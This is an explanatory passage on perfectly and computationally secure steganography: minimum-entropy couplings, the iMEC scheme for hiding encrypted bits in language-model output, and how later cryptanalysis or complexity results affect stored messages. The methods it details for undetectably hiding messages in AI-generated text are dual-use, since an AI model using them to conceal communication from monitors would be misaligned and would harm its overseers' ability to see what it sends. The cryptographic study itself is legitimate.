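A sender who shares a long key and knows the exact probabilities of the channel can have perfect security at a high rate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe all such schemes in terms of couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution whose marginals are those two distributions.

Suppose Alice is sending the weather report that begins "Tomorrow will be" and has encrypted one hidden bit with a one-time pad, so the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table shows one possible coupling of this encrypted bit with the next word.

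| Encrypted bit | sunny | cloudy | wet | foggy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, Alice sends "sunny" with probability 0.8 and "foggy" with probability 0.2. If it is 1, she sends "cloudy" with probability 0.6 and "wet" with probability 0.4. The totals in the last row are the normal probabilities, so the warden learns nothing. Bob can read the bit from any of the four words.

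Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. Security alone does not make a coupling useful. If Alice ignored the bit and picked a normal word, that would be a coupling too, but Bob would learn nothing. The amount Bob learns is

entropy of the encrypted bits + entropy of the documents − entropy of the pair

Perfect security fixes the first two terms, so Alice does best with a minimum-entropy coupling, which makes the entropy of the pair as small as possible. In the table, the word determines the bit, so the pair has the same entropy as the word alone, 1.85 bits, and Bob learns exactly one bit.

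Finding the best coupling is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Approximate methods come within one bit of the minimum entropy and still preserve both distributions exactly, so the approximation costs capacity but not security. The scheme of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, iMEC, applies such a method repeatedly:

1. Alice divides the encrypted hiddentext into blocks of, say, 16 bits. At first Bob considers all values of each block equally likely.
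2. For each token, she picks the block that Bob is most uncertain about and couples his probabilities for that block with the model's probabilities for the token.
3. She draws a token from the part of the coupling that belongs to the block's true value.
4. Alice and Bob both update the probabilities for the block.
5. They stop when little uncertainty remains, and Bob takes the most likely value of each block.

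Bob may still guess wrong, but in the experiments this affected fewer than one bit in a million. The measured relative entropy was about as small as the rounding errors of 64-bit arithmetic, so on a real computer the scheme is very slightly less than perfectly secure. Blocks of 20 bits used the most entropy but took about ten times as long as running the model. Yan and Murawaki consider the method hard to use with a full vocabulary, because the work for each token grows slightly faster than the size of the vocabulary.

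Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimate that 30 seconds of generated speech could hide 225 kilobytes. But they also report that the speech model has 0.35 bits of entropy per sample. At 24,000 samples per second, 30 seconds provides only 252,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, so they probably meant 225 kilobits.

The theorem also requires the encrypted bits to be exactly uniform. A one-time pad achieves this for any hiddentext, even one the warden chooses, but uses one key bit per hidden bit. If Alice and Bob instead stretch a 128-bit key with a PRG, the encrypted bits look uniform only to efficient observers. The coupling then turns pseudorandom bits into pseudorandom text, and a warden who tries every key can detect any message much longer than 128 bits. A perfect coupling with a short key is therefore computationally secure, like *Discop* or range coding.

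Knowing the distribution is an equally strong requirement. In Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, Cachin says that perfectly simulating human writing is not feasible. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in photographs and other media, says the same of digital media. But both limits disappear if the normal traffic itself comes from a generative model.

Some channels allow perfect security even if Alice doesn't know the probabilities. If documents are independent and follow the same distribution, any two different documents are equally likely to occur in either order. Alice can draw two postcards and, if they differ, use their order to send one encrypted bit. Beach then mountain could mean 0, and the reverse could mean 1. If the cards are the same, she sends them anyway and Bob ignores them. With nine beaches for every mountain, a pair differs 18 per cent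 of the time, so a 128-bit hiddentext takes about 1,420 cards on average and never decodes wrongly. STF would need 4,224 cards and would occasionally fail.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), by Boris and Daniil Ryabko, extends perfect security to channels in which each document depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Alice needs to know only an upper limit on that number. As the blocks get longer, the number of hidden bits per document approaches the channel's Shannon entropy. These schemes also need a one-time pad for perfect security, and they fail on channels with unlimited memory, such as ordinary conversation.

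### What happens to old messages when an assumption fails

Perfect and statistical security do not expire. If Alice used a truly random key and nobody ever learns it, no later discovery will help a warden who kept her documents. Under computational security, a warden who finds nothing today can store the documents and test them again in twenty years. Switching to a stronger scheme would protect only the messages Alice sends from then on.

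Suppose a government employee hides a story for a reporter using the reporter's elliptic-curve public key. If someone later builds a large quantum computer, a warden who kept the documents can use it to compute the reporter's secret key and read the hiddentext. The hiddentext was undetectable when the employee sent the documents, but they could still become evidence against the employee.

Signatures carry less of this risk because von Ahn and Hopper use them only against active attacks. A warden who learns to forge signatures twenty years later cannot go back and test how Bob would have reacted. Alice also encrypts her signatures, so the stored documents remain undetectable as long as the encryption is secure.

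The signature scheme HAWK, a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, lost half its expected strength in July 2026 after surviving two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexpected symmetry in the scheme's mathematical structure after about 60 hours of work. The estimated number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after its publication.

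The attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect ML-KEM or lattice-based cryptography in general. No stegosystem described here uses HAWK, and nobody had deployed it. The attack still takes exponential time, so it would not invalidate a proof that only requires insecurity to become negligible as keys get longer. But Alice has to pick a particular key length, and if a similar attack halved the strength of a PRF with 128-bit keys, the security of her stored messages would drop to about 64 bits. Doubling the key length would restore the original security level only for new messages.

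Stegosystems are more likely to use the cipher AES as their PRF. Anthropic also reports an improved attack on AES, but it requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs and works only on a version with seven of the ten rounds, so it doesn't affect the full cipher.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, along with a computer-checked version. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for a formula with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables each.

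Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes 2 to the power of a constant times

n·log n′/√n′, where n′ = log n

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but only slightly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent equals n for a formula with 65,536 variables and is still three quarters of n for one with 2⁶⁴. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that people already use to solve such formulas in practice.

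The refutation removes the support for many hardness results, although those results may still be true. It also rules out a particularly strong kind of one-way function, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits and inversion requires 2^(cn) steps for an n-bit input. Inverting such a function amounts to satisfying a formula whose variables are the input bits and whose clauses have a fixed size, and the new algorithm covers all such formulas.

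The new algorithm does not disprove the existence of one-way functions, and the steganographic proofs never assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A one-way function only has to resist algorithms that run in polynomial time, and the new algorithm is far slower than that. For most functions it is also slower than guessing the input, because writing a complicated function as a formula adds variables for the intermediate results. If a function with a 128-bit input becomes a formula with 10,000 variables, a slight improvement on 2^10,000 steps still takes far longer than trying all 2^128 inputs. Fortnow gives the same reason why the algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem.

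A proof that P = NP, by contrast, would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has an efficient method of finding them, so one-way functions could not exist. Public-key steganography and the PRF-based schemes would lose their security, but Alice could still use a one-time stegosystem with a truly random key. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in rare cases and easy in typical ones.
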